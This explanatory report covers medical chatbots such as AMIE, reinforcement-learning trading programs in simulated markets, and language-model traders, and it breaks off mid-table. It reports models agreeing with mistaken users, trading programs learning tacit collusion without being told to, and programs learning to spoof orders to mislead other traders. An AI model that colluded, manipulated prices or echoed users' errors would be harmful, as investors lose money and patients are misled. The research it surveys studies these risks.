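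The three models date from 2024. Current ones are more accurate and may be better at asking questions, so they could narrow the gap that Bean and colleagues found. Better medical knowledge alone wouldn't close it, because the 2024 models could already identify the relevant conditions nearly all the time. Real patients may also fare differently from the participants, who imagined symptoms from a written description. A real patient can say exactly where it hurts but may be frightened or confused.

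### Letting the system ask the questions

A system can get fuller information by leading the conversation. Google's experimental medical chatbot, AMIE, asks about symptoms and medical history before it suggests possible diagnoses. Researchers tested it with patients who had booked an urgent appointment at a Boston primary care clinic, and published the results in *The Lancet* in October 2026. Of the 114 people who enrolled, 98 completed both the online conversation and the appointment. The clinic's final diagnosis was AMIE's first suggestion in 56% of cases, among its first three in 75% and among its first seven in 90%, according to Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026).

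A doctor watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient seemed to be in danger or distress. No doctor had to stop one, but TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that the supervisors noted one invented statement and clarified medical points in five conversations. The lack of stops is encouraging but not conclusive, since a system that needed one in 3% of conversations would still have about a 5% chance of needing none in 98. The clinic had also screened out emergencies, and the study excluded people with known pregnancies or psychiatric complaints.

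The conversations seem to have been useful to clinicians. In 44 cases, the clinician read AMIE's report before the appointment and answered a questionnaire about it, and in 33 of these the clinician said it had helped them prepare. One clinician judged that AMIE had done mild harm by listing lymphoma, a cancer, as a possible diagnosis, because this might have made the patient anxious. Evaluators who didn't know who had written each treatment plan found the doctors' plans more practical and better value than AMIE's, though the doctors, unlike AMIE, had a full medical record and a physical examination to work from.

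AMIE's results are more encouraging than those of Bean and colleagues, but every patient in the Boston study was about to see a clinician. A wrong suggestion could worry them, but it was unlikely to stop them from getting treatment. Many people who use a consumer chatbot are trying to decide whether to see a doctor, so a wrong answer can keep them from getting care.

### How medical answers go wrong

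**Invented facts**, such as a made-up test result, are the best-known failure. A doctor can check them against the patient's record, but a patient usually has nothing to check them against. AMIE produced one invented statement in 98 conversations, which is too little data to estimate a reliable rate, but at a rate of 1%, 10,000 in every million conversations would contain an invented statement.

**Omissions** are harder to notice than false statements. Suppose someone asks about a headache and receives accurate advice on rest, water and painkillers, but isn't told that a sudden, very severe headache can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. Every sentence in the answer is true, so checking each one would not reveal the omission. Language models can also reduce omissions. In the first Penda study, the largest improvement was in history-taking, where clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer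 errors.

**Misjudging urgency** can do more harm than a wrong diagnosis. A patient sent to hospital with the wrong diagnosis will probably get a better one there, but a patient told to wait may not. In the Oxford study, people tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was, whether or not they used a chatbot. A single accuracy score doesn't distinguish underestimates from overestimates, just as it doesn't distinguish missed cancers from false alarms in screening, so developers need to report how often a system makes each error.

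**A model can learn to agree with mistaken users** when it is trained on people's ratings, because raters may prefer answers that support what they already believe. Closed questions can have a similar effect. Several participants in the Oxford study asked questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" Stress can contribute to many symptoms, so the truthful answer is nearly always yes, but that answer can leave a mistaken belief in place. In two conversations, the model focused on a single term from the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the problem. MAI-DxO's designers tried to prevent this kind of error by having one of its five roles argue against the leading diagnosis.

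All these failures are harder to predict because **answers vary with wording**. Two participants in the Oxford study described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Even identical messages can get different answers, because the software usually picks from the likely words partly at random. A developer who tests only one version of each question could therefore see a correct answer and miss a dangerous one.

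Supervision catches some of these errors but not all. Experts judged 4.2% of the red warnings in the Penda trial to be unsafe or inappropriate. Penda's clinics see about 1,000 patients a day, so if a third of visits produced a red warning, close to the rate at the end of the earlier study, clinicians would see about 14 unsafe or inappropriate warnings daily. A trained clinician read each warning in the trial, and the investigators didn't attribute any serious harm to the tool. Some people in the Oxford study steered a chatbot away from its mistakes, but a patient alone at home is much less able to do this than a clinician.

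### From a correct diagnosis to better health

A correct diagnosis from an AI system improves a patient's health only if the doctor accepts it, it changes the treatment, and the new treatment works better. As an invented example, suppose an AI system's corrections would raise the number of correct diagnoses among 1,000 patients from 700 to 900 if doctors accepted them all. If doctors accept half of the 200 corrections, 100 patients get a better diagnosis. If the new diagnosis changes the treatment for a third of them, and the new treatment prevents a serious problem in one case out of ten, about three patients benefit. That is 0.3% of patients, from a system that could have raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. Harm from unnecessary tests or false alarms could cancel out even that benefit.

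Simulated patients also make the task easier. The Gatekeeper in Microsoft's test answers precisely, in clinical language, and never forgets a symptom or misunderstands a question. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with language models in place of the human participants. The chatbots did better with the simulated users than with real people, and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated. Because the gap varies from case to case, a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from the simulated score. Exam scores were also a poor guide. On some topics, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

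MAI-DxO may well help patients, and Microsoft plans to test it with real ones at Beth Israel Deaconess. Patients who agree to take part will use the system alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. This will show whether the agent can get the facts it needs from a real person, but not whether patients would be healthier if doctors followed its advice. Finding that out would take a trial that measures patients' health, and it might have to be very large. Agweyu and colleagues report estimates that detecting a modest difference in rare events in primary care, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would require more than 100,000 patients.

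## What happens when trading programs learn by trial and error?

A trading program gets feedback on its decisions much sooner than a program that treats sepsis, which makes trial and error more practical. But other traders respond to the program's orders, and some of them may be programs that are learning too. In simulations, competing RL programs have learned to trade less aggressively and share higher profits without being told to cooperate. It is much less certain that they would do so in a real market.

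### What firms use RL for

The best-known use of trial-and-error learning in trading is splitting large orders into smaller ones, as Royal Bank of Canada's Aiden does. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) reviews research on such programs. Some learn when to place each small order, and others learn to choose between market orders, which trade at once at the best available price, and limit orders, which wait for a price the trader has set.

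An RL program can also act as a market maker, which offers to buy and sell the same asset all day and earns the gap between the two prices, for example by buying at $9.99 and selling at $10.01. If many people sell to it and few buy, it accumulates shares that could lose value, so it lowers both prices to attract buyers. The program's state includes its holdings and recent trades, and its actions are the two prices it sets. Its reward is trading profit, usually less a penalty for large holdings.

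A third use is hedging, which means making trades that offset a risk the firm already has. A bank that sells a customer the right to buy 100 shares at a fixed price loses money if the shares rise, so it holds some of the shares itself. The number it should hold changes as the price moves, and every adjustment costs money. The textbook formula for that number assumes that trading is free and continuous. An RL program can learn when to hold slightly too many or too few shares rather than pay for another trade, provided its reward counts both the trading costs and the remaining risk.

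Nasdaq uses RL in one of its order types. Investors who place a "midpoint extended life order" agree to wait a few milliseconds for a trade halfway between the best buying and selling prices. The wait gives them some protection from faster traders who can tell that the price is about to move. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a version in which an RL program adjusts the wait. Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, an interview with two finance professors, cites it as a sign that AI is spreading in trading. The program controls only the length of the wait, within limits that Nasdaq set, and doesn't decide what to buy or how much, so a single bad decision can do little harm.

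### One large order, sold in pieces

Koulouris and Campajola's model shows the basic trade-off in splitting an order. A program has 100 shares, priced at $10 each, and ten periods in which to sell them. The state is the current price, the number of shares left, the period, and the record of prices and the program's own trades so far. The action is the number of shares to sell now. Each sale has two effects on the price:

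price received = last price − 0.002 × shares sold

next price = last price − 0.001 × shares sold + random change

The first effect applies only to the current sale, while the second also lowers what later sales bring in. The reward in each period is the cash from the sale minus $100, which is a tenth of the shares' original value. Over ten periods, the rewards add up to zero if the program sells everything at the original price, and to a negative number if it gets less.

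Suppose the random change is typically about 10 cents per period. A single seller would then face these choices:

| Schedule | Average cost of selling | Typical swing in proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 shares at once | $20.00 | $0 |
| 2 sales of 50 | $12.50 | $5 |
| 5 sales of 20 | $8.00 | $11 |
| 10 sales of 10 | $6.50 | $17 |

Koulouris and Campajola's reward depends only on the average cost, so a lone seller would learn to spread the sale over all ten periods. A cautious firm might also subtract the typical swing from the reward. Two sales of 50 would then be the best of these four schedules, with a combined penalty of $17.50. The designer therefore sets how much risk the program takes by choosing the reward.

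This example doesn't need RL, because the price effects are fixed and known. RL is more useful when they vary with the time of day or market sentiment. Koulouris and Campajola describe earlier research in which programs adapted to changes in price impact that the programs couldn't observe directly.

### Why practice markets mislead

Past prices come from a market in which the program didn't trade. If the program practises on a recording of those prices, its sales don't lower the price, so selling everything at once appears to cost nothing. In the example, it would cost $20. The error hardly matters for a small order, which would barely move the price, but it grows with the size of the order.

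A simulator can make the price respond to trades, but someone has to decide how strongly. Suppose the simulator sets the first price effect at 0.001 per share when the real value is 0.002. In the simulator, the cautious firm's penalty would be $10 for selling everything at once and $12.50 for two sales of 50. The program would learn to sell everything at once, which would cost $20 in the real market. Firms use simulators anyway because learning with real money is slow and expensive, as Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) point out in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*.

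Conditions also change after training. If a program was trained only on quiet months, its training may not have included a day when most buyers withdraw. A firm can start with small live orders and raise the program's limits gradually, which would reveal some problems while losses are small. But small orders can't show how the market would respond to large ones.

Developers can also mislead themselves by testing many strategies on the same data. Suppose a worthless strategy returns zero on average, with a typical yearly swing of 10 percentage points. If a firm tests 1,000 independent strategies like this on one year of prices, the best will probably show a gain of about 32%. Developers of RL programs do a similar search when they compare versions with different rewards, inputs and settings. They can get a fairer estimate by testing the best version once on data they didn't use to choose it,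 as long as they don't try again after a bad result.

### A market with two learning traders

A trading program that works well alone may behave differently when its rivals are learning too. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on how markets operate, describes tacit collusion as the leading concern about learning traders. In tacit collusion, traders all compete less aggressively, without agreeing to, and earn more than they would under normal competition. This differs from herding, in which many participants take the same position at the same time.

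Dou and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on this in securities trading. Their simulated market extends a standard model by the economist Albert Kyle. In each period, traders exchange a new asset that expires at the end of the period, such as an option on its last day. The market has four kinds of participant:

- **Informed speculators**, usually two, know what the asset will be worth. These are the RL programs.
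- **Noise traders** buy or sell random amounts for reasons unrelated to the asset's value.
- **Information-insensitive investors** ignore news. They buy when the price is below the asset's average value and sell when it is above.
- **A market maker** sees only the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders. It sets a price that limits both its own holdings and the gap between the price and the true value.

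A speculator's profit is the number of units it buys multiplied by the difference between the true value and the price. Buying more pushes the price up, which reduces the profit on every unit. For example, suppose the asset is worth $1 more than average, and the price starts at the average and rises by one cent for each unit the speculators buy. Without noise traders, the results would be:

| Behaviour | Units bought by A and B | Profit of A | Profit of B | Remaining error in the price |
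|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 33.3 and 33.3 | $11.11 | $11.11 | 33 cents |
| Cartel | 25 and 25 | $12.50 | $12.50 | 50 cents |
| A breaks ranks | 37.5 and 25 | $14.06 | $9.38 | 38 cents |

Competition here means the Nash equilibrium, in which neither speculator can gain by changing its order while the other's stays the same. Both would earn more if they both bought less, but then each could gain by buying more at the other's expense. Buying less also leaves the price further from the true value, so other investors learn less from it.

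Dou and colleagues measure collusion by how much of the possible extra profit the programs obtain:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means full competition, and 1 means a perfect cartel. In the example, a profit of $12.15 each would score 0.75. Even a high score can mean a small gain in profit, because a perfect cartel of two earns only 12.5% more than two competitors.

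### How a program gives up on a good strategy

The speculators use Q-learning, a form of RL that keeps a table of Q-values, which estimate the long-run profit from taking each action in each state. The state consists of the previous price and the true values of the previous and current assets. With 3,100 possible states and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 entries. The program usually picks the order with the highest Q-value, but sometimes picks one at random to explore. The share of random choices gradually falls to zero.

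After each trade, the program updates one entry:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + ρ × best next Q)

The learning rate α (alpha) is the weight given to the latest result. The discount factor ρ (rho) does the same job as γ in the earlier formulas. "Best next Q" is the highest value in the table for the state that comes next. Suppose an order has a value of 10, α is 0.1 and ρ is 0.95. The program places the order, loses 5 and reaches a state whose best value is 10:

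0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5 + 0.95 × 10) = 9 + 0.45 = 9.45

Now suppose this was an aggressive order that lost money only because noise traders happened to buy at the same time and pushed up the price. If a cautious order has a value of 9.8, the program now chooses that instead. Once exploration has ended, it stops placing the aggressive order, so it gets no new results that could correct the estimate. The aggressive order's value can then stay at 9.45 for good, provided the cautious order performs well enough to keep its own value higher.

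Good luck has a less lasting effect. A profit of 6 would have raised the estimated value to 10.55, but the program would have kept placing the order, and ordinary results would have brought the estimate back down. Noise affects the profits of large orders most, so the program is more likely to discard aggressive trading than cautious trading.

More practice doesn't necessarily fix this. In the main experiments, each program tried each order size about 1.3 million times on average through random exploration alone. But α was fixed at 0.01, so the latest 200 results for an entry carry about 87% of the weight, and a recent run of bad luck can outweigh a long record. A lower α reduces the bias but slows learning.

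### Two routes to higher profits

Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each set of market conditions, continuing each session until no program had changed its strategy for a million periods. Under a wide range of conditions, the programs earned higher profits than they would have under competition, but they did so in two ways.

**Price triggers** developed when random orders were small and information-insensitive investors had a strong presence. Under these conditions, the last price indicated fairly accurately how aggressively the other program had traded. The programs traded cautiously after a moderate price move and aggressively after a large one, so a program that abandoned cautious trading gained once and then lost. In the main test of these conditions, Δ was about 0.75 and profits were about 10% above the competitive level.

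The programs learned this response on their own. While they were choosing mostly at random, aggressive orders looked best. As exploration faded, both programs traded aggressively and earned little, so their estimates of the value of those orders fell. Occasional experiments then showed that cautious trading was profitable when the last price move had been moderate. When both programs traded cautiously, the next move was also moderate, which led to more caution. After a large move, aggressive trading was still the best option, and it worked as a punishment even though neither program had a concept of punishment.

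The researchers tested this by adding an unexpected order from the noise traders. An order equal to about 0.25% of a speculator's average order caused no reaction. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off about equally aggressive trading, which mostly faded after two periods. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' inputs, the extra profit disappeared. This is good evidence that the programs' reactions to the price sustained the higher profits.

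**Biased learning** dominated when random orders were large, or when information-insensitive investors had little presence. Both programs had discarded aggressive orders after unlucky losses, and trading less aggressively raised the profits of both. When the researchers forced one program to trade more aggressively for a single period, it gained at the other's expense, and the other didn't react. The first program then returned to its less aggressive order even though it had earned more. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

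| | Price triggers | Biased learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction when one program trades harder | Both trade harder in the next period and lose | None |
| Effect of larger random orders | Less collusion | More collusion |
| Effect of giving future profits more weight | More collusion | Little change |
| Who pays | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders, and often information-insensitive investors too |

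In the main test of price triggers, information-insensitive investors lost about 108 units of money per period to the two speculators. They would have lost about 98 if the speculators had competed, so collusion accounts for only about a tenth of the loss. Both routes to collusion also made prices less informative and the market less liquid, so trades moved the price more. The effect generally weakened as the number of speculators rose from two to nine.

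The conditions for price triggers were also narrow. In the main test, random orders were only about a thousandth the size of a speculator's typical order. When they were roughly a fifth of that size, biased learning largely replaced price triggers. One firm's orders are usually a small part of all trading in a large market, so price triggers would probably be hard to sustain there.

### Is this really collusion?

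In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objected to the word "collusion". He asked how traders could have a secret agreement when the abstract of the paper, by Dou and colleagues, rules out "agreement, communication, or intent". Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour. In their sense, traders collude if they earn more than they would by competing, and if each could briefly gain at the others' expense by changing strategy.

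Brown's objection is stronger against biased learning, in which a program isn't punished if it stops holding back. Dou and colleagues accept that some earlier researchers might not call this collusion. Price triggers are closer to an ordinary cartel, because a program that stops holding back loses future profits. Whether the behavior is called collusion matters legally, because the law often depends on intent, but other investors lose the same amount either way.

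The sessions in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period per second, day and night, that would be between about eight months and 1,600 years. In a discussion of the paper, finance researcher Hao Yang questioned whether firms really train programs for that long, whether they have enough data, and whether market conditions stay the same for long enough.

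Programs can train much faster in simulated markets. Each of Dou and colleagues' experiments took no more than about six hours on 400 processor cores, and they note that hedge funds often train execution programs in simulation. This addresses the question about training time but not the one about changing conditions. The two programs in the experiments also learned by trading with each other, whereas rival firms would normally train their programs separately, each in its own simulator. The main experiments don't show whether separately trained programs would start to cooperate once they traded in the same market.

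Engineers could also remove the bias. After each trade, a program can estimate what its other possible orders would have earned and update its estimates for those too, so that an estimate no longer stays stuck after a bad result. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, found that this kind of update eliminated the effect, and that a program could gain 23% of a period's competitive profit by trading differently from a biased rival. A firm that noticed this would have a good reason to improve its program, and its rivals would then have to follow.

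An earlier version of the paper by Dou and colleagues suggests that such a race might not happen. When the programs could adjust their own learning rates, they tended to settle on less advanced versions, even though a program could have gained by upgrading alone. But in a real firm, people choose the algorithm, and they can look for a better one in ways that a Q-learning program can't. Biased learning therefore seems most likely to last where firms buy similar software and rarely examine it, although Goldstein says in the Wharton interview that similarity between algorithms helps both kinds of collusion but isn't necessary for either.

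Yang also pointed to a related simulation in which Q-learning market makers didn't undercut each other's prices, which makes trading more expensive for investors. In one of Yang's own studies, Q-learning speculators attacked a currency less often than they could have, and so avoided triggering crises. The same excessive caution can therefore make one market less competitive and another more stable.

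### Do other kinds of program do the same?

Koulouris and Campajola found cooperation with a newer RL method, proximal policy optimisation, which trains a neural network instead of filling in a table. They trained ten pairs of programs on the order-splitting task, in which both programs in a pair sold 100 shares of the same company. Neither could see the other's trades, only their effect on the price. In all ten pairs, both programs sold slowly at first and ended up with lower costs than competing sellers would have had.

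The researchers then trained a new program to exploit this restraint, and forced one member of each original pair to begin with the new program's first trade. The other member responded by selling faster from the second period, which lowered the price while its partner still had shares to sell. In every pair, this response cost the program that had deviated more than it had gained. This happened within a single sale, so the programs didn't need to meet repeatedly. But the researchers had set random price changes almost to zero. In a real market, ordinary price swings would hide much of what each program was doing.

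Tran and Yu tested Q-learning programs and language models. They made an exact copy of a running market, forced one trader in the copy to trade harder for one period, and compared the other trader's behaviour in the two versions. In their main trading market, the Q-learning programs' caution was 86% of the way from the competitive level to a cartel-like level, but they did not react when a rival traded harder. This result supports the finding on biased learning. It provides little evidence about price triggers, because that market had no information-insensitive investors, and Dou and colleagues' theory predicts that price triggers can't develop without them.

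Profits can be a misleading sign of collusion between language models. Tran and Yu used RL to train a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to trade against copies of itself. In some runs it settled on an order equal to the asset value stated in its instructions. In one market this earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, about as much as a cartel would earn. But the model didn't respond to its rival, and it traded the same way when it was alone. By Tran and Yu's formula, the same behavior would have looked highly competitive in a market with half as much random trading.

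None of the language models that traded without special training reacted when a rival traded more aggressively unless their instructions told them to, and they earned no more than competitive profits. Their messages did not reliably predict their behavior. When Qwen3-8B traders could message each other, about 80% of their messages proposed acting together, but none of the traders reacted when another stopped cooperating.

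The results were less reassuring in a separate game about setting product prices. GPT-5.2 matched a rival's 10% price cut, though it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. The researchers also trained Qwen3-0.6B against a rival that often undercut it, and the model learned to copy the rival's last price. When two copies of the trained model played each other, this copying was enough to deter a 10% price cut and keep prices high in four of nine runs. Two firms using the same model could therefore keep prices high without intending to form a cartel. These models were small or older, so newer ones could be more or less prone to keeping prices high.

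### Learning to manipulate prices

A program can also learn to profit by misleading other traders. One method is spoofing, which means placing an order with the aim of cancelling it before anyone accepts it. Suppose a program wants to sell 1,000 shares and the best offer from a buyer is $10.00. It places a large order to buy at $9.99. Other programs treat this as a sign of demand and raise their offers to $10.02. The program sells its shares for $20 more than it would have received and cancels the large order. If its reward is based only on profit, it is rewarded as much for this $20 as for $20 earned honestly.

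Researchers have found that trading programs that use reinforcement learning can learn to manipulate prices in simulated markets. Some learned to place orders that moved other traders' prices, and others learned to push up a benchmark price when they held a contract whose value depended on it. A program can learn these strategies without the developer describing them, as long as it can place and cancel orders and trade with others who react to them.

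The results depend heavily on how the simulator models those reactions. If the simulated traders respond too readily to large orders, spoofing will look more profitable than it is. Real firms also watch for spoofing, and their programs may ignore suspicious orders. Still, a program trained in a market where spoofing works could try it in a real market, even if it isn't profitable there.

Developers can reduce the program's reward when it produces suspicious patterns, or block certain orders altogether. A ban on cancelling orders wouldn't work, because honest market makers constantly cancel and replace orders as prices change. If the penalty is based on a list of known tricks, the program could still find one that isn't on the list.

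### Has anyone found this in a real market?

All the trading experiments described here are simulations. No one appears to have documented RL programs colluding in a real securities market, although Dou and colleagues report a remark by Gary Gensler, a former chair of the SEC, that machines in high-frequency trading already show cooperative behaviour.

The evidence is stronger for ordinary goods. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a paper on competing language models, says there is substantial evidence that pricing algorithms raise prices in practice. But a shop can easily see and respond to a rival's price, while a trader usually sees only a market price that combines many people's orders, and may not know who the rivals are. The findings on shop prices therefore make collusion between trading programs more plausible but don't show that it happens.

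The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that trading programs compete properly, because this kind of collusion would be hard to spot. People have colluded in securities markets in ways that left a visible trace. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted many large stocks in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. A program that trades too cautiously may leave no such pattern, since it looks much like one with poor information.

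Tran and Yu's test can tell these apart, but it requires an exact copy of the market, and nobody can copy a real exchange exactly. They suggest testing a firm's program in a simulated replica instead. The result would depend on how realistically the replica responded to the program's orders, and unrealistic responses are also the main weakness of the simulators firms use for training.

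## What do language and vision models change in markets?

Most trading programs work from numbers, such as prices and order sizes. Language models let a program also trade on news, company reports and web pages, and vision models let it use price charts and satellite photographs. Researchers have reported high profits from both, but those profits often shrink once trading costs are included, or once the model is tested on outcomes that couldn't have been in its training data. When programs trade on text and pictures, a convincing fake can move prices.

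### From a headline to a trade

The best-known test of a language model as a news trader is in Lopez-Lira and Tang's *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023). In the latest version, from October 2025, they gave GPT-4 headlines about 4,123 US companies from October 2021 to May 2024, all after the model's training text ended in September 2021. The prompt told GPT-4 to act as a financial expert and answer YES if a headline was good for the company's share price in the short term, NO if it was bad and UNKNOWN if it was unclear. The researchers scored these answers as 1, −1 and 0.

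In December 2023, for example, a headline reported that the insurer Cigna had dropped its attempt to buy a rival, Humana, and planned to buy back its own shares. A commercial sentiment program scored this as good news for Humana. GPT-4 labeled it as not good news, on the grounds that Humana's shareholders might lose the extra money a buyer would have paid them.

The strategy bought shares with positive scores and shorted those with negative scores, which means it borrowed and sold them, to buy them back later at a lower price if they fell. If the news came out before 9 a.m., the strategy entered the trades when the market opened and exited them at the close.

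Most of the price change after overnight news had already happened by the time the market opened. GPT-4's scores matched the market's first reaction on 93% of days, but nobody who waited to read the headline could have profited from that reaction. The strategy could earn only from the slower drift that followed, which averaged 0.34% a day. Bad news accounted for 0.26 percentage points of this, and the drift was much stronger in small companies. Prices reflected earnings reports almost at once but took longer to reflect news about dividends or insiders' share dealings.

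Without trading costs, the strategy would have gained about 700% over the whole period. A cost of 0.05% for buying and later selling a share cuts this to just over 300%, and a cost of 0.1% cuts it to just over 100%. At 0.2% the strategy is unprofitable. It replaces nearly all of its holdings every day, both the shares it has bought and those it has sold short, so a 0.2% cost comes to about 0.38% a day, which is more than the daily profit of 0.34% before costs. The strategy works best on small companies' shares, which are usually the most expensive to trade.

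The profits also fell over time. The Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of profit relative to risk, is the average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by the typical yearly swing in returns. A fund that beats cash by 8% a year, with swings of 16%, has a ratio of 0.5. Before costs, the headline strategy's ratio was 6.54 in the last three months of 2021, 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024.

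Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that prices began to react faster as more investors used language models. This is plausible for the later years, but ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so its users can't have caused the first and largest fall. The 2021 figure also covers only three months and may have been partly luck.

### Tests that measure memory

These researchers used headlines from after GPT-4's training to avoid *look-ahead bias*, which occurs when a test lets a strategy use information from the future. Suppose a researcher asks a model trained on text from 2024 to choose shares as if it were January of that year. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia rose about 170% in 2024, and the training text probably included many articles about it. If the model picks Nvidia, a test on 2024 prices will show a large profit that reflects the model's memory rather than its judgment. Telling the model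 to ignore everything after January doesn't reliably solve this. JPMorgan's test of its investment agents on two decades of prices had the same weakness.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) estimates how strongly a model has memorized information about each company and period, to separate memory from reasoning. It examines forecasts of share prices from headlines and of companies' investment spending from transcripts of their calls with analysts. Memory accounted for a "non-trivial share" of the apparent skill, and the effect varied with the task, model and prompt wording.

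*DatedGPT* (2026) takes a more direct approach, using models trained only on text from before a certain date. It compares their trading signals with those of similar models whose training text ran past the test period:

| Model | Daily return without future text | Daily return with future text | Change in Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, instruction-trained | 0.283% | 0.330% | 3.20 to 3.65 |
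| PIT-4B | 0.296% | 0.327% | 3.37 to 3.52 |
| PIT-4B, instruction-trained | 0.059% | 0.097% | 0.86 to 1.46 |

Training on text written after the headlines raised the returns of the two strongest models by 10% to 17%, so most of their apparent skill at reading headlines did not come from memory. This bias is probably worse when a model chooses shares to hold for months, because far more articles are about how a company did in a given year than about how its share price moved on a particular day.

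### Charts and satellite photographs

In *(Re-)Imag(in)ing Price Trends*, Jiang, Kelly and Xiu (2020) applied a vision model to share prices. They drew each company's recent prices as a small chart, with a vertical bar for each day's range and marks for the opening and closing prices. A convolutional network, a type of model also used to read mammograms, then estimated the probability that the price would rise. Drawing a chart puts every company on the same scale, so a pattern looks the same in a $5 share as in a $500 share.

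According to BSIC's *Technical Analysis on Steroids* (2026), Jiang and colleagues trained their network on US prices from 1993 to 2000 and tested it on prices from 2001 to 2019. The strategy was to buy the shares the network rated most likely to rise and sell short those it rated least likely to. LeCompte's *Machine-assisted Stock Price Pattern Analysis* reports that, with monthly trading and equal amounts in each share, the Sharpe ratio reached 2.5, compared with 1.3 for older rules based on price trends. Jiang and colleagues also found that patterns from US shares worked about equally well in other countries.

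Investing equal amounts in every share means trading heavily in small companies, so costs could remove much of the gain. Researchers who tested a related network in 2023 reported Sharpe ratios of 1.57 to 3.03 after costs. But BSIC, a student investment club at Bocconi University in Milan, got only 0.42 before costs over a recent five-year period, compared with 0.78 for the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The club's strategy did well until early 2024 and then stopped making money. One student project can't overturn the original result, but competing traders may have eliminated the profit by using the same strategy since the result was published.

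Satellite photographs can contain information that share prices don't yet reflect. A vision model counts the cars in a retailer's car parks, and a trader compares the total with the count for the same weeks a year earlier. If there are more cars, sales have probably risen, and the trader buys the shares before the company reports its results.

*On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data*, by Katona, Painter and colleagues, examines trading on car counts from images of about 67,000 stores belonging to 44 US retailers. Trading on these counts would have earned 4% to 5% more than a standard benchmark in the three days around quarterly results, before the cost of the images, which few individual investors could afford. Those without the images tended to trade in the wrong direction, so part of the profit came at their expense.

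### Language models against buying and holding

Most published tests of language-model traders are short and cover few companies. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, list earlier systems tested on as few as three shares for three months. They reran two of these systems, FinMem and FinAgent, on data from 2004 to 2024 and included companies that later failed or left the stock market. A test on today's famous companies uses only shares that turned out well.

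Each system decided every day whether to buy, sell or hold a share. When the researchers chose the shares at random, the average results were:

| Strategy | Yearly return | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the shares and hold them | 6.7% | 0.32 | 35% |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 28% |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | 24% |

The two systems had smaller falls, probably because they held cash part of the time, but this didn't make up for their lower returns. When the researchers selected shares that had recently risen, FinAgent earned 14.0% a year, against 9.9% for buying and holding, though its Sharpe ratio was still lower. Some of the test data may have been in the models' training text, which should have helped them, so the poor results are stronger evidence against the systems.

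The reruns also cast doubt on the earlier claims. The FinMem paper had reported a 62% gain on Tesla shares over six months. For the same shares and dates, Li and colleagues got a gain of 20% with GPT-4o-mini and 5% with the larger GPT-4o. FinMem still did better than simply holding Tesla, which would have lost 20%, but a reported profit that depends so much on the choice of model is a poor guide to future profits.

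The researchers concluded that the systems were too cautious in rising markets and took too much risk in falling ones. The conclusion about rising markets has better support, because they counted a year as falling only if the S&P 500 lost at least 20%, and 2008 appears to be the only such year in their data.

GPT-4o is now an old model, but newer ones haven't clearly done better at picking shares. Klement's *AI cannot pick stocks* describes a test in which Zhu and colleagues at Tsinghua University had ten models trade Chinese shares. The test period ran from 2024 to April 2026, and the researchers removed company names and other identifying details so that the models couldn't trade from memory. Five of the ten models beat the main index, which gained 36.9%. Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 85.3%, while Kimi lost 24.2%.

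The researchers then separated the skill of choosing individual companies from the effect of favouring broad types of share, such as those of small or fast-growing companies. Choosing individual companies added 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 and reduced the return of the other nine models. Qwen's large gain therefore came from the types of share it held, which may do badly in another year.

*StockBench* (2025) reports more favourable results. Over four months outside the models' training data, most models beat a buy-and-hold portfolio, which gained 0.4%. Several earned more than 2%, and the best limited their largest fall to between 11% and 14%, compared with 15.2% for the portfolio. But a difference of about two percentage points over four months could easily be luck. Models trained to reason at length didn't consistently do better than ordinary ones.

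### Live trading contests

Live trading avoids look-ahead bias because a model can't have been trained on prices that don't exist yet. In October 2025 the startup Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies in a contest called Alpha Arena. After 17 days only two had made a profit. The balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* add up to about $42,300, a combined loss of 30%.

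Nof1 then ran four contests at once in US technology shares. Eight models took part in each, and together they lost about a third of their money in two weeks, according to Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*. Six of the 32 results were profitable. ForkLog reports that Grok 4.20 made money in all four contests, so the other seven models made money in only two of their 28 attempts.

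In a separate test at the University of Hong Kong, agents built on ten model families traded currencies for six weeks. Jiang, Li and colleagues found in *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* that Qwen, Kimi and Seed earned the most, while GPT and GLM roughly broke even.

| Live contest | Models | Length | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
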